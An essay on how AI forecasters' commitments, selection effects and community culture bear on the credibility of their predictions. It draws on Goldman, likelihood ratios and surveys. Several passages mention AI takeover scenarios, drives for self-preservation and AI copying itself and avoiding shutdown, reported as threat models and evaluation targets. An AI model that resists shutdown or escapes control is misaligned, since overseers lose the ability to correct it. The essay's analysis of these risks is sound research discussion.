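# How AI forecasters' social and institutional commitments affect the credibility of their predictions

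## Who forecasts AI and how an outsider can judge them

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability and how that will affect work, science and human safety. Governments and investors act on these estimates, but most people who rely on a forecast cannot check the reasoning behind it. They are outsiders, meaning they have to decide whom to believe without the expertise to settle the question themselves.

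Outsiders have difficulty judging AI forecasts because well-informed people give conflicting answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists from April and May of that year. It asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Supposing AGI arrives this century, the median expert's answer was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in the October 2026 edition of his yearly State of AI Report. Mowshowitz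 (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. Two months earlier, Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, had flatly denied that AI would take off in the next six months.

Forecasters disagree partly over definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich's prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody can mark it right or wrong without first picking a definition. But forecasters would still disagree a good deal if they agreed on definitions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' economic forecasts differ less because of beliefs about how fast AI will improve, and mainly because of beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy,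 which better benchmark results will not settle.

An outsider who cannot follow an AI forecaster's argument looks at the forecaster instead. Many forecasters have commitments, meaning ties that give them a reason other than the evidence to hold or state a view. These include a salary, a grant, a circle of friends, a moral conviction or a public position. Money can make people say things they do not believe, while friends and convictions have more influence on what they believe. A public position mostly makes it harder to change one's mind.

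### The forecasters and their ties

Company leaders and staff have the most obvious financial ties to the industry. Their shares gain value when investors expect a lot from AI, which gives them a reason to predict fast progress. Investors like Benaich have the same reason. People disagree about whether these ties also give them a reason to predict danger. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks they do, and says the industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival AI companies, may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but they add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The suspicion is hard to test, because an executive who calls AI safe helps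 to sell it, but calling it dangerous can also promote it by making it sound powerful. If self-interest explains both statements equally well, it doesn't help an outsider decide which is true.

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, funders, forums and organisations that deal with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes views that many people in this community and the AI industry have come to share. They expect that AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that these systems will transform the world soon after they arrive. Williams rejects the explanation that these people are charlatans, because those who take the views seriously include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting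 records.

The best-known forecast from this community is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It depicts AI systems that improve themselves and surpass human intelligence within two or three years. *AI Futures Project*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises the scenario's two endings. In one, international competition leads to a catastrophic loss of human control, and in the other, coordinated action slows development and averts disaster.

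The ties behind AI 2027 are unusually easy to look up. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced it, is funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, according to its website. Kokotajlo used to work on governance at OpenAI and, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), left because of concerns that it was acting recklessly. Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded an advocacy organisation, the Center for AI Policy. Other staff came through safety fellowships and research centres. A forecast of slow and harmless progress would have embarrassed this group and undercut its purpose and perhaps its grants. One reason to take its predictions seriously is that Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the same website.

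Academic researchers depend on grants, publications and their standing among colleagues. Many take part in the debate as anonymous survey respondents; Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their stakes are harder to see than a shareholding but are not necessarily smaller. Researchers who want funding have a reason to make their field look important, and a professor whose methods are losing out to ever larger models may have a reason to find those models disappointing.

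Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. On AGI they differ little from the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found a median forecast of 2047 for superforecasters, three years earlier than the experts' median. They have something at stake, although they look neutral. In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat superforecasters at their own work, and Good Judgment, the company that sells their predictions, objected to the summary. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* maintains that the answer is "Superforecasters plus AI". That may well be right, but a company that sells human forecasts would be expected to say so.

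Critics of fast-progress claims are a varied group. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites Ramez Naam's argument that no runaway self-improvement is imminent, and doubts that the debate should depend on that question. The most developed alternative comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and treats it as transformative but not as a separate species. They have commitments too, and are open about them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call the essay the most influential thing either of them had done, and explain that they renamed their newsletter after it and plan to publish a book on it in 2027. One heading in the guide reads "It is hard to understand one worldview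 when you're committed to another", which applies to them as much as to anyone.

Every group has ties, so a tie alone doesn't settle whether a forecaster is credible. An outsider needs to know in which direction the tie biases the forecaster, how strongly, and whether other evidence about the person outweighs it.

### What an outsider can look at

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a "novice" who faces two experts with contradictory claims, and lists five places to look for evidence:

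- **Arguments.** The novice can rarely check an expert's premises, but can watch how the debate goes. Goldman counts "dialectical superiority", answering an opponent's points when the opponent cannot answer one's own, as a sign of greater expertise.
- **Agreement.** Other experts may side with one of the two. Their number means little if they merely repeat a leader's opinion.
- **Appraisal by "meta-experts".** These are people in a position to grade the experts. Degrees, professional accreditation and work experience count as grades of this sort.
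- **Interests and biases.** One expert may have a reason to lie or to see things crookedly.
- **Track record.** One expert may have been right more often before.

People who accuse forecasters of hype tend to overlook Goldman's point that interests can do more than lead experts to lie. They can also bias experts' opinions, making them less accurate "even if sincere". Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that anyone lied, and part of it could arise if companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the colleagues and meta-experts whom a novice would consult have it too.

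He suspects that track records may be the best of the five sources. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only specialists can assess today. In 2000, for example, only an astronomer could work out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Forecasts suit this test well in principle, but the largest claims about AI can be checked only after the outsider has had to act on them.

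Anderson (2012), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful about outsiders. She argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can judge which scientists to trust, and she applies her method to global warming. The first criterion is expertise, which ranges from laypeople, through people with a doctorate in the field, to its leading researchers. The second is honesty, and warning signs include conflicts of interest, fabricated data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. The third is epistemic responsibility. Responsible experts submit their work to peer review, share data, tell colleagues about their findings before the press, and answer objections. Anderson calls it "dialogic irrationality" to keep repeating a claim after it has been refuted. The outsider then looks for a consensus among the experts who meet these criteria,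 and suspends judgement if there is none.

This works better for the climate than for AI. AI forecasters have no consensus, and people who must set policy or choose a career cannot suspend judgement for long. Anderson's ladder of expertise also captures only part of the relevant skill, since a prize-winning machine-learning researcher may never have practised prediction. Almost everybody would do badly on the publishing test. AI 2027 came out as a website and *AI as Normal Technology* as an essay from a free-speech institute, and much of the argument since then has taken place in newsletters and podcasts. The philosopher Neil Levy objects to all such criteria, but even someone who accepts them needs to know how much each one should change their opinion.

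### How much a sign is worth

Goldman uses a tool from probability theory for this, the likelihood ratio. Call any observable fact about a forecaster that an outsider treats as evidence of reliability or unreliability a signal. The same arithmetic covers signals and the forecaster's statements. One asks how probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true, and divides by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

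likelihood ratio = P(observation | hypothesis true) ÷ P(observation | hypothesis false)

The outsider updates by multiplying the odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation is no evidence.

Suppose the outsider initially gives a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that AI will do most AI research by 2030. The invented figures below show how a commitment affects a forecast. The executive leans towards "yes" whatever the truth is, and the critic leans equally strongly towards "no".

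| Who says what | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive says yes | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 29% |
| Executive says no | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 12% |
| Critic says no | 75% | 90% | 0.83 | 22% |
| Critic says yes | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 45% |
| Forecaster without ties says yes | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |

The estimate hardly changes when the executive or the critic says what is expected, but it changes a lot when either says the opposite, because such statements are rare and their frequency depends substantially on whether the hypothesis is true. The executive's "yes" still counts slightly in favour of the hypothesis. It would count against it only if executives said "yes" more often when the hypothesis was false, and a financial interest alone gives no reason to think they do.

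In *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues*, Johnson (2022) asked 534 Americans in October 2015 how they would choose between two disagreeing groups of scientists. Each participant read about one real dispute, on dark matter, dietary salt or nanotechnology, and then rated 22 cues that might help them choose. The seven classes of cues were interests, shared values, credentials, performance, demographics, the number of scientists or studies on each side, and research quality. Participants rated each cue on how reliably it indicated competence, how reliably it distinguished the two groups, how often it appeared in their sources of information, how often they used it, and whether an average American could use it. They then picked the three best and three worst cues.

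Experience in the field, the type of degree and the quality of the research, such as replication and control groups, scored highest. Interests and demographics scored lowest. Past accuracy, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence, did well in some of the direct rankings but did not reach the top three on the rating scales that Johnson emphasised. The sample was not representative (74% were women, and education was above average), and many people gave identical scores across scales, so the main results come from the roughly 345 who did this least. What people say they value could also differ from what sways them, but in separate experiments with eight of the cues, the two orderings matched fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71.

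It is odd that interests ranked so low, because members of Johnson's focus groups had brought up scientists' financial stakes unprompted. Johnson wonders whether the larger sample assumed that both sides had interests, so that this cue could not help them choose between the two. If so, respondents were treating interests as evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1. The cues they preferred have the same problem with AI, where people with long experience and the right degrees are on every side.

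### Sincerity, competence and accuracy

Disputes about credibility often confuse sincerity, competence and accuracy. A sincere forecaster says what she believes, a competent one has the knowledge and skill to form good beliefs about the question, and an accurate forecast matches what happens. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI is some evidence that he means what he says about the company, but it says little about whether he can predict the year in which AI will automate research. Lifland's place on the leaderboard is evidence of competence, at least on questions like those he answered there. Critics who say executives are merely selling something are questioning their sincerity, and even if the critics are right, the executives' forecasts may still be accurate.

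Accuracy is the hardest of these to establish, since a single outcome rarely settles it. If an expert gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039, the forecast isn't proved wrong if AGI arrives in 2038 or if it doesn't. Readers can also misunderstand what was predicted. Todd notes that AI 2027 gave a modal forecast, the course of events its authors thought most likely, and not a median, the date by which they thought the odds were even. The two can be years apart when progress is uneven, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will fault the authors for a prediction they did not make.

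## How selection shapes what a group of forecasters believes

People who expect grave danger from AI often reply to sceptics that they have not engaged with the arguments. This reply has some force, because someone who has spent years on a question usually knows more about it than someone who has read two articles. If nearly everyone who has studied the case for AI risk accepts it, an outsider seems to have agreement among people who know the subject, which is one of the things Goldman recommends looking for.

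People choose whether to study AI risk, and those who find the idea plausible when they first hear it are more likely to do so. Their later agreement may therefore be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the conclusion filters which people or arguments one sees. A group can be unanimous because its members all learned the truth, or because the people who would have disagreed chose other work.

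### Why the people who know an argument tend to believe it

The economist Philip Trammell analysed this problem in the essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* He imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. Each person hears a first round of arguments and judges their strength with some random error, so some people overrate the arguments and others underrate them. Those who find the arguments weak leave. The rest take their remaining objections to an advocate, who answers with a second round of arguments, and the process repeats.

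After a few rounds of discussion, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, because those who were unconvinced left before hearing them. This can happen even if most people in a random sample would reject the claim after hearing every argument.

Long arguments make the problem worse. Suppose a case has five steps, and each step convinces 80% of the people who hear it. If 1,000 people hear the first step, 800 go on to the second, about 410 hear the last, and about 328 accept the whole case. Believers make up 80% of the people who heard the last step, but only a third of the original 1,000. Each person who left rejected a step that four in five people find convincing, so every sceptic's objection seems eccentric to the believers, even if the case is wrong.

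Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, has met advocates who describe almost exactly this experience. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he paraphrases them as saying that newcomers each have a different reason for rejecting the danger, so advocates can convince them all, but only by talking to them one at a time. The advocates take this as a sign that the objections are weak, but under Trammell's model they would have the same experience if their own argument were bad.

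One LessWrong reader objected that the model makes believers too open-minded. If only random error kept them in the group, a single new counterargument should make many of them leave, but committed believers in fringe ideas don't usually leave so easily. The reader concluded that lasting biases must also play a part. That seems right, and it makes the believers' agreement even less informative.

Another reader had become convinced of AI risk over four years, partly because the critics they read did not seem to understand the main points. The person who had posted Trammell's essay agreed that poor criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the selection effect severely limits how much anyone can learn from it. The critics who leave early know the case least well, and some publish their reasons, so an outsider should expect poor criticism whether the case is good or bad.

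### An example with 1,000 people

Agreement among people who have studied an argument can be weak evidence that it is sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 people are predisposed to accept an argument. Half of them study it, and 90% of these 50 people accept it whether or not it is sound. Only 5% of the other 900 study it. They are better judges of it, and 60% of them accept it if it is sound, compared with 20% if it is not. Among everyone who studied the argument, about 76% would therefore accept it if it is sound and 57% if it is not.

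| Group | People | Number who study it | Accept it if sound | Accept it if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predisposed | 100 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 45 | 27 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 72 (76%) | 54 (57%) |

Most people who studied the argument accept it, whether or not it is sound. Suppose an outsider starts with a 25% estimate that the argument is sound, then meets one person who studied it and accepts it. The likelihood ratio is 76 divided by 57, or about 1.3, which raises the estimate to 31%. If the outsider knows that this person was predisposed, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 25%. If the person is one of the other 900, the ratio is 3 and the estimate rises to 50%. If someone from the 900 studied the argument and still rejects it, the ratio is 0.5 and the estimate falls to 14%.

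An outsider who knew every number in the table could tell the two cases apart by the overall acceptance rate, but in practice nobody knows how many people were predisposed. With 300 predisposed people instead of 100, an unsound argument persuades 77% of those who study it, slightly more than the sound argument does in the table.

The complaint that sceptics have not engaged with the argument is also true whether or not the argument is sound, so it is almost no evidence of soundness. Among the 900 people who were not predisposed, 98% of those who do not accept the argument have never studied it if it is sound, and 96% if it is unsound.

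Converts from the unpersuaded group give an outsider the most information, but their number alone can mislead. Even the unsound argument persuades nine people in this group, and each could write a sincere account of how studying it changed their mind. Another 36 studied it and remained unconvinced, and they have less reason to write about it. An outsider needs to know what share of the initially unpersuaded people who studied the argument changed their minds, and hardly anyone collects that figure.

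### Surveys of people who know the arguments

The best-known attempt to link familiarity with ideas about AI to concern about it is the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did AI safety research. They rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

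Many respondents knew little about AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. It refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). A similar pattern appeared for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

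Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but people who are already worried about AI would also be more likely to read about instrumental convergence, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and worry. The correlation is small, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and recruitment may have inflated it. Most of the safety researchers, roughly ten people, came through a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also funded the survey. They knew the terms and strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a mean agreement of 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics.

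Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is a large part of what the term means. A sceptic could also argue that the most concerned respondents, too, may have failed to engage with a relevant subject, because they were slightly less familiar with machine learning.

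One part of the survey could in principle separate learning from selection, because it randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages to read. Three warned about powerful technology: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects very fast AI progress. The fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants became very slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from noise. The readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the result can't rule out that longer study changes minds.

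In March 2026 an audience at Harvard answered the same questions before and after a one-hour event on AI risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who came. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin moderated and raised counterarguments.

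Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The Harvard audience was asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers, but that assumption alone seems very unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Most people who think the danger is negligible wouldn't attend a talk with that title.

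After the event, the mean estimate had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Hearing the arguments therefore probably moves newcomers, at least in the short term, though there was no control group and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The experts may have kept their estimates because they already knew the arguments or because they knew the arguments' weaknesses, and two changes are too few to tell which. Before the event, familiarity had no significant correlation with estimates of the risk. The pattern that Field found was missing among these attendees, who had all chosen to come, as one would expect if interest in the danger draws people in whether or not they have read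 much about it.

### Making sceptics engage

Testing whether the arguments persuade people who would otherwise leave requires getting those people to stay. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), the tournament had 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pathogens. They forecast the risks to humanity over the coming century, explained their reasoning, and had incentives to persuade one another.

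Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that have since resolved, so their accuracy does not settle which group to believe.

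Some people thought the tournament had been too shallow or had brought in the wrong experts, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting, online discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement had suggested them. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, also paid for the project.

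The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that keeps the economy or the population tiny for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
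| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap remained so large that a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments also explain only part of the small shift on the concerned side. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and ordinary people had begun to take more notice of the danger after GPT-4 came out.

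These sceptics had clearly looked into the question. They spent 80 hours on it, more than twice as long as the concerned group, and the institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum did notice that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out a point. The concerned group had begun its own summary by saying that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

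The sceptics and the concerned group both thought that very capable AI would almost certainly arrive this century, but they differed about what would happen next and how quickly. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned group also relied more on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to predict the future.

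Many of the sceptics said they would change their estimates if AI systems showed dangerous behaviour in practice. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap.

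The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the definition of catastrophe partly explained the disagreement. It left out cases where AI systems take control of the world while the economy grows and many people stay alive, and Greenblatt estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes worth worrying about. The institute replied that it had also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That question still leaves out a takeover without mass death, but the gap between the medians makes it unlikely that the wording caused most of the disagreement.

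### What unmoved sceptics show

Readers of the institute's summary argued at length about whether the result should make anyone doubt the case for AI risk. A superforecaster who had taken part in the tournament, but not the collaboration, thought it should. The superforecaster argued that long and complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if careful people spend many hours on one and are not persuaded, we should suspect that it is wrong too. The superforecaster also thought the two sides had unequal stakes, because superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas people in AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right.

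Others pointed out that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they were sceptical. They had already heard the arguments in the tournament without being convinced. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group replied that the result was still informative, because deeper study could have exposed flaws in their reasoning and raised their forecasts by a few points.

These claims are compatible, as the likelihood ratio shows. Suppose, as in the example of the 900, that a sound argument would move 60% of superforecasters who had not heard it before, and an unsound one 20%. Staying unmoved then has a likelihood ratio of 40 divided by 80, or 0.5. Among people who have already resisted the argument once, a second, longer exposure might move 15% if it is sound and 5% if it is not. Staying unmoved again then has a ratio of 85 divided by 95, or about 0.9, which is only weak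 evidence against the argument.

The superforecaster replied that the organisers of the earlier tournament had not picked superforecasters for their scepticism, and the arguments had not persuaded them there either. This is a fair point, but the tournament's less filtered participants discussed AI in less depth than those in the collaboration, who had already made up their minds. A better test would be to pick superforecasters at random and pay each for 80 hours of work on AI risk.

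Even that test would have a selection problem, because superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and on such questions it is usually right to assume that little will change. Tournaments may therefore select people who are slow to believe in drastic change, a habit that helps with most forecasts but would mislead them if AI is about to transform the world. AI researchers are selected by career choice, which Kestin and Soares note could bias their estimates of the risk downwards, since people who think AI may kill everyone have a reason not to build it.

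People in such projects also often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars who can run experiments together often fail to change one another's minds, so people arguing about the year 2100 are unlikely to do better, and their firmness is weak evidence about which side is right.

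One reader found the sceptics' reasons unconvincing and suspected that they had not thought deeply enough about the arguments. Another replied that the sceptics' arguments were good and that the first reader simply disagreed with them. If people count someone as having engaged with the arguments only once that person agrees, everyone they count will agree, whatever the truth is. The complaint that sceptics have not thought enough is meaningful only if advocates say in advance how much study would be enough.

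### Arguments can be selected too

Sempere thinks selection acts on arguments as well as people. A small, intelligent community has spent much time developing the case for danger from AI, and no community has put the same effort into the case against. Someone who reads everything and weighs it fairly will then find the case for danger stronger, but might have found the opposite if the effort had gone the other way. In the discussion that followed, Sempere gave the example of MIRI, an organisation that promotes concern about AI and had no counterpart on the other side.

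A colleague in Samotsvety, whom Sempere quotes, compares this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection, while most of their opponents have never heard the defenders' best points. The defenders can sincerely feel what the colleague calls "dialectical superiority", which is what Goldman wants novices to look for. Similarly, people who think the case for AI risk is nonsense don't spend years writing against it. Their objections would probably be weak if someone asked for them as they left, but might become much stronger with years of work.

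The same colleague mentions one of the comparison's limits. Defenders of evolution also built up a large library of replies to creationists, and they were right. It is normal for one side to develop most of the arguments when the other side is wrong, so the imbalance makes a victory in debate less impressive but does not show that the case for AI risk is bad.

One defender of the case for AI risk thought that people had probably put more total effort into arguing against it than for it, but that the effort against it was shallower, suited to casual conversations and newspaper columns. Sempere's point was about sustained work, so this concedes most of it. The defender also trusted the community to look for arguments in both directions, and had once written a post warning against extreme pessimism. Sempere's side was unimpressed, because most of what the defender and MIRI published still stressed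 the danger. Members who criticise their own community's estimates do help, but their criticism doesn't replace the views of people who left the community or never joined.

The imbalance is smaller now, because Narayanan and Kapoor work steadily on the case against a sudden transformation. Their readers have the opposite problem, since they are unlikely to find the best case for one in a newsletter named after the opposing thesis.

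In the same essay, Sempere still puts the chance of AI doom at around 10%. The essay is aimed mainly at people who put it at 80% or more. Sempere acknowledges writing it partly in reaction to a rationality camp, having worked there and come to distrust how organisers isolated participants from their normal lives. That experience is also a commitment, but readers can take it into account because Sempere discloses it.

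The Samotsvety colleague suggests setting aside the arguments and asking how people's views tend to change as they become better informed. This is a good question, but Trammell's problem applies here too, because most people who become well informed about AI risk already found it plausible. To answer the question, an outsider would have to know what these people believed before they started reading.

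## What sociologists find in communities that forecast together

Selection affects who joins a community of forecasters, and members then influence one another. They learn which questions matter, whose estimates to start from and what a good argument looks like. Sociologists have studied such habits among particle physicists, missile engineers and climate modellers, and some now study people who forecast AI.

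Many sociologists of science study a community's beliefs without first deciding whether they are true. David Bloor made this a rule in the 1970s and called it symmetry: researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Under this rule, they can't attribute other people's beliefs to friends and funders while attributing their own to the evidence. Anyone who thinks that living among AI researchers in Berkeley makes people expect AGI soon should also ask how working in a university department affects people's expectations.

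A belief can be shaped by social commitments and still be true. In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie asks whether any technical knowledge is "genuinely insulated from politics and the clash of organizational interests". In *Reading Response*, Loukissas (2006) says MacKenzie's work is about "how facts are produced". However people come to agree on a missile's accuracy, whether it hits its target is still a matter of fact. An outsider should care how a group came to its belief mainly because the group might have come to it even if it were false. Social pressure of that kind pulls the likelihood ratio of the group's agreement towards 1 but not below it, so the agreement becomes weaker evidence for the belief without becoming evidence against it.

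### The AI safety community as an epistemic culture

Karin Knorr Cetina introduced the term "epistemic culture" in the 1990s for the practices through which a field comes to know things, including its tools, methods, styles of reasoning and ideas about what counts as evidence. She worked inside laboratories much as an anthropologist would, and found that high-energy physicists and molecular biologists worked so differently that it made little sense to speak of one scientific method. The physicists put great effort into understanding the errors of their own detectors, while the biologists were more likely to respond to a failed experiment by changing the procedure and trying again. A newcomer to either field needs time to see why people there find an argument convincing.

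Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues applied this idea to AI in a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, calls the study an ethnography and reports that the researchers observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. An abstract from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists four "core sites": web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

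Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the forums. Each step is reasonable and nobody has hidden anything from the student, but one network has supplied the books, the career plan and much of the later reading, so the student has had few chances to meet a well-informed person who rejects the premises.

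The study describes forecasting as both a product of the community and one of the practices that sustain it. One plausible reason is that members base decisions on forecasts. A student who believes AGI will arrive within five years may skip a doctorate, and a donor with the same belief may spend quickly. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, criticizes the community for also relying heavily on probabilities of human extinction when it advises governments. Once people have based careers, grants and policy proposals on a forecast, anyone who revises it disrupts many plans, including those of friends.

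The abstract refers to a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". If that is right, a member who lowers an estimate of the danger may also seem to care less about preventing it. A critic of AI hype who started to think that the companies were right about the pace of progress could face similar doubts about their commitment.

Ethnographers can show how such pressures arise, but not how many years they add to or take off a forecast. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to describe only the AI safety community. They left out the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as biased software and whose members often oppose the safety community. This falls short of symmetry, because a reader who sees only one group described as a culture may conclude that the other just follows the evidence. Some of the researchers were colleagues at the Princeton centre,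 which Narayanan has directed, so readers who discount AI 2027 because of its authors' connections should also discount this study somewhat.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws two worries from the study: that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that it risks becoming a monoculture, in which people share the same ideas and therefore the same mistakes. It proposes that researchers document and publish their work so that strangers can challenge it. This would help with long-range forecasts less than with experiments, because the most important inputs to a forecast are often judgements that nobody can rerun.

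In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and mapped who had written with whom. Among people with at least two such papers, 83.1% of co-author links were between people in the same field. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels.

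These figures are good evidence of a divide, but it may be no wider than the divides between other neighbouring fields. Specialists mostly write with other specialists, and Roytburg and Miller don't make that comparison. They also found that 51% of the people in the network had work that matched keywords from both camps, so many of them know something about both subjects.

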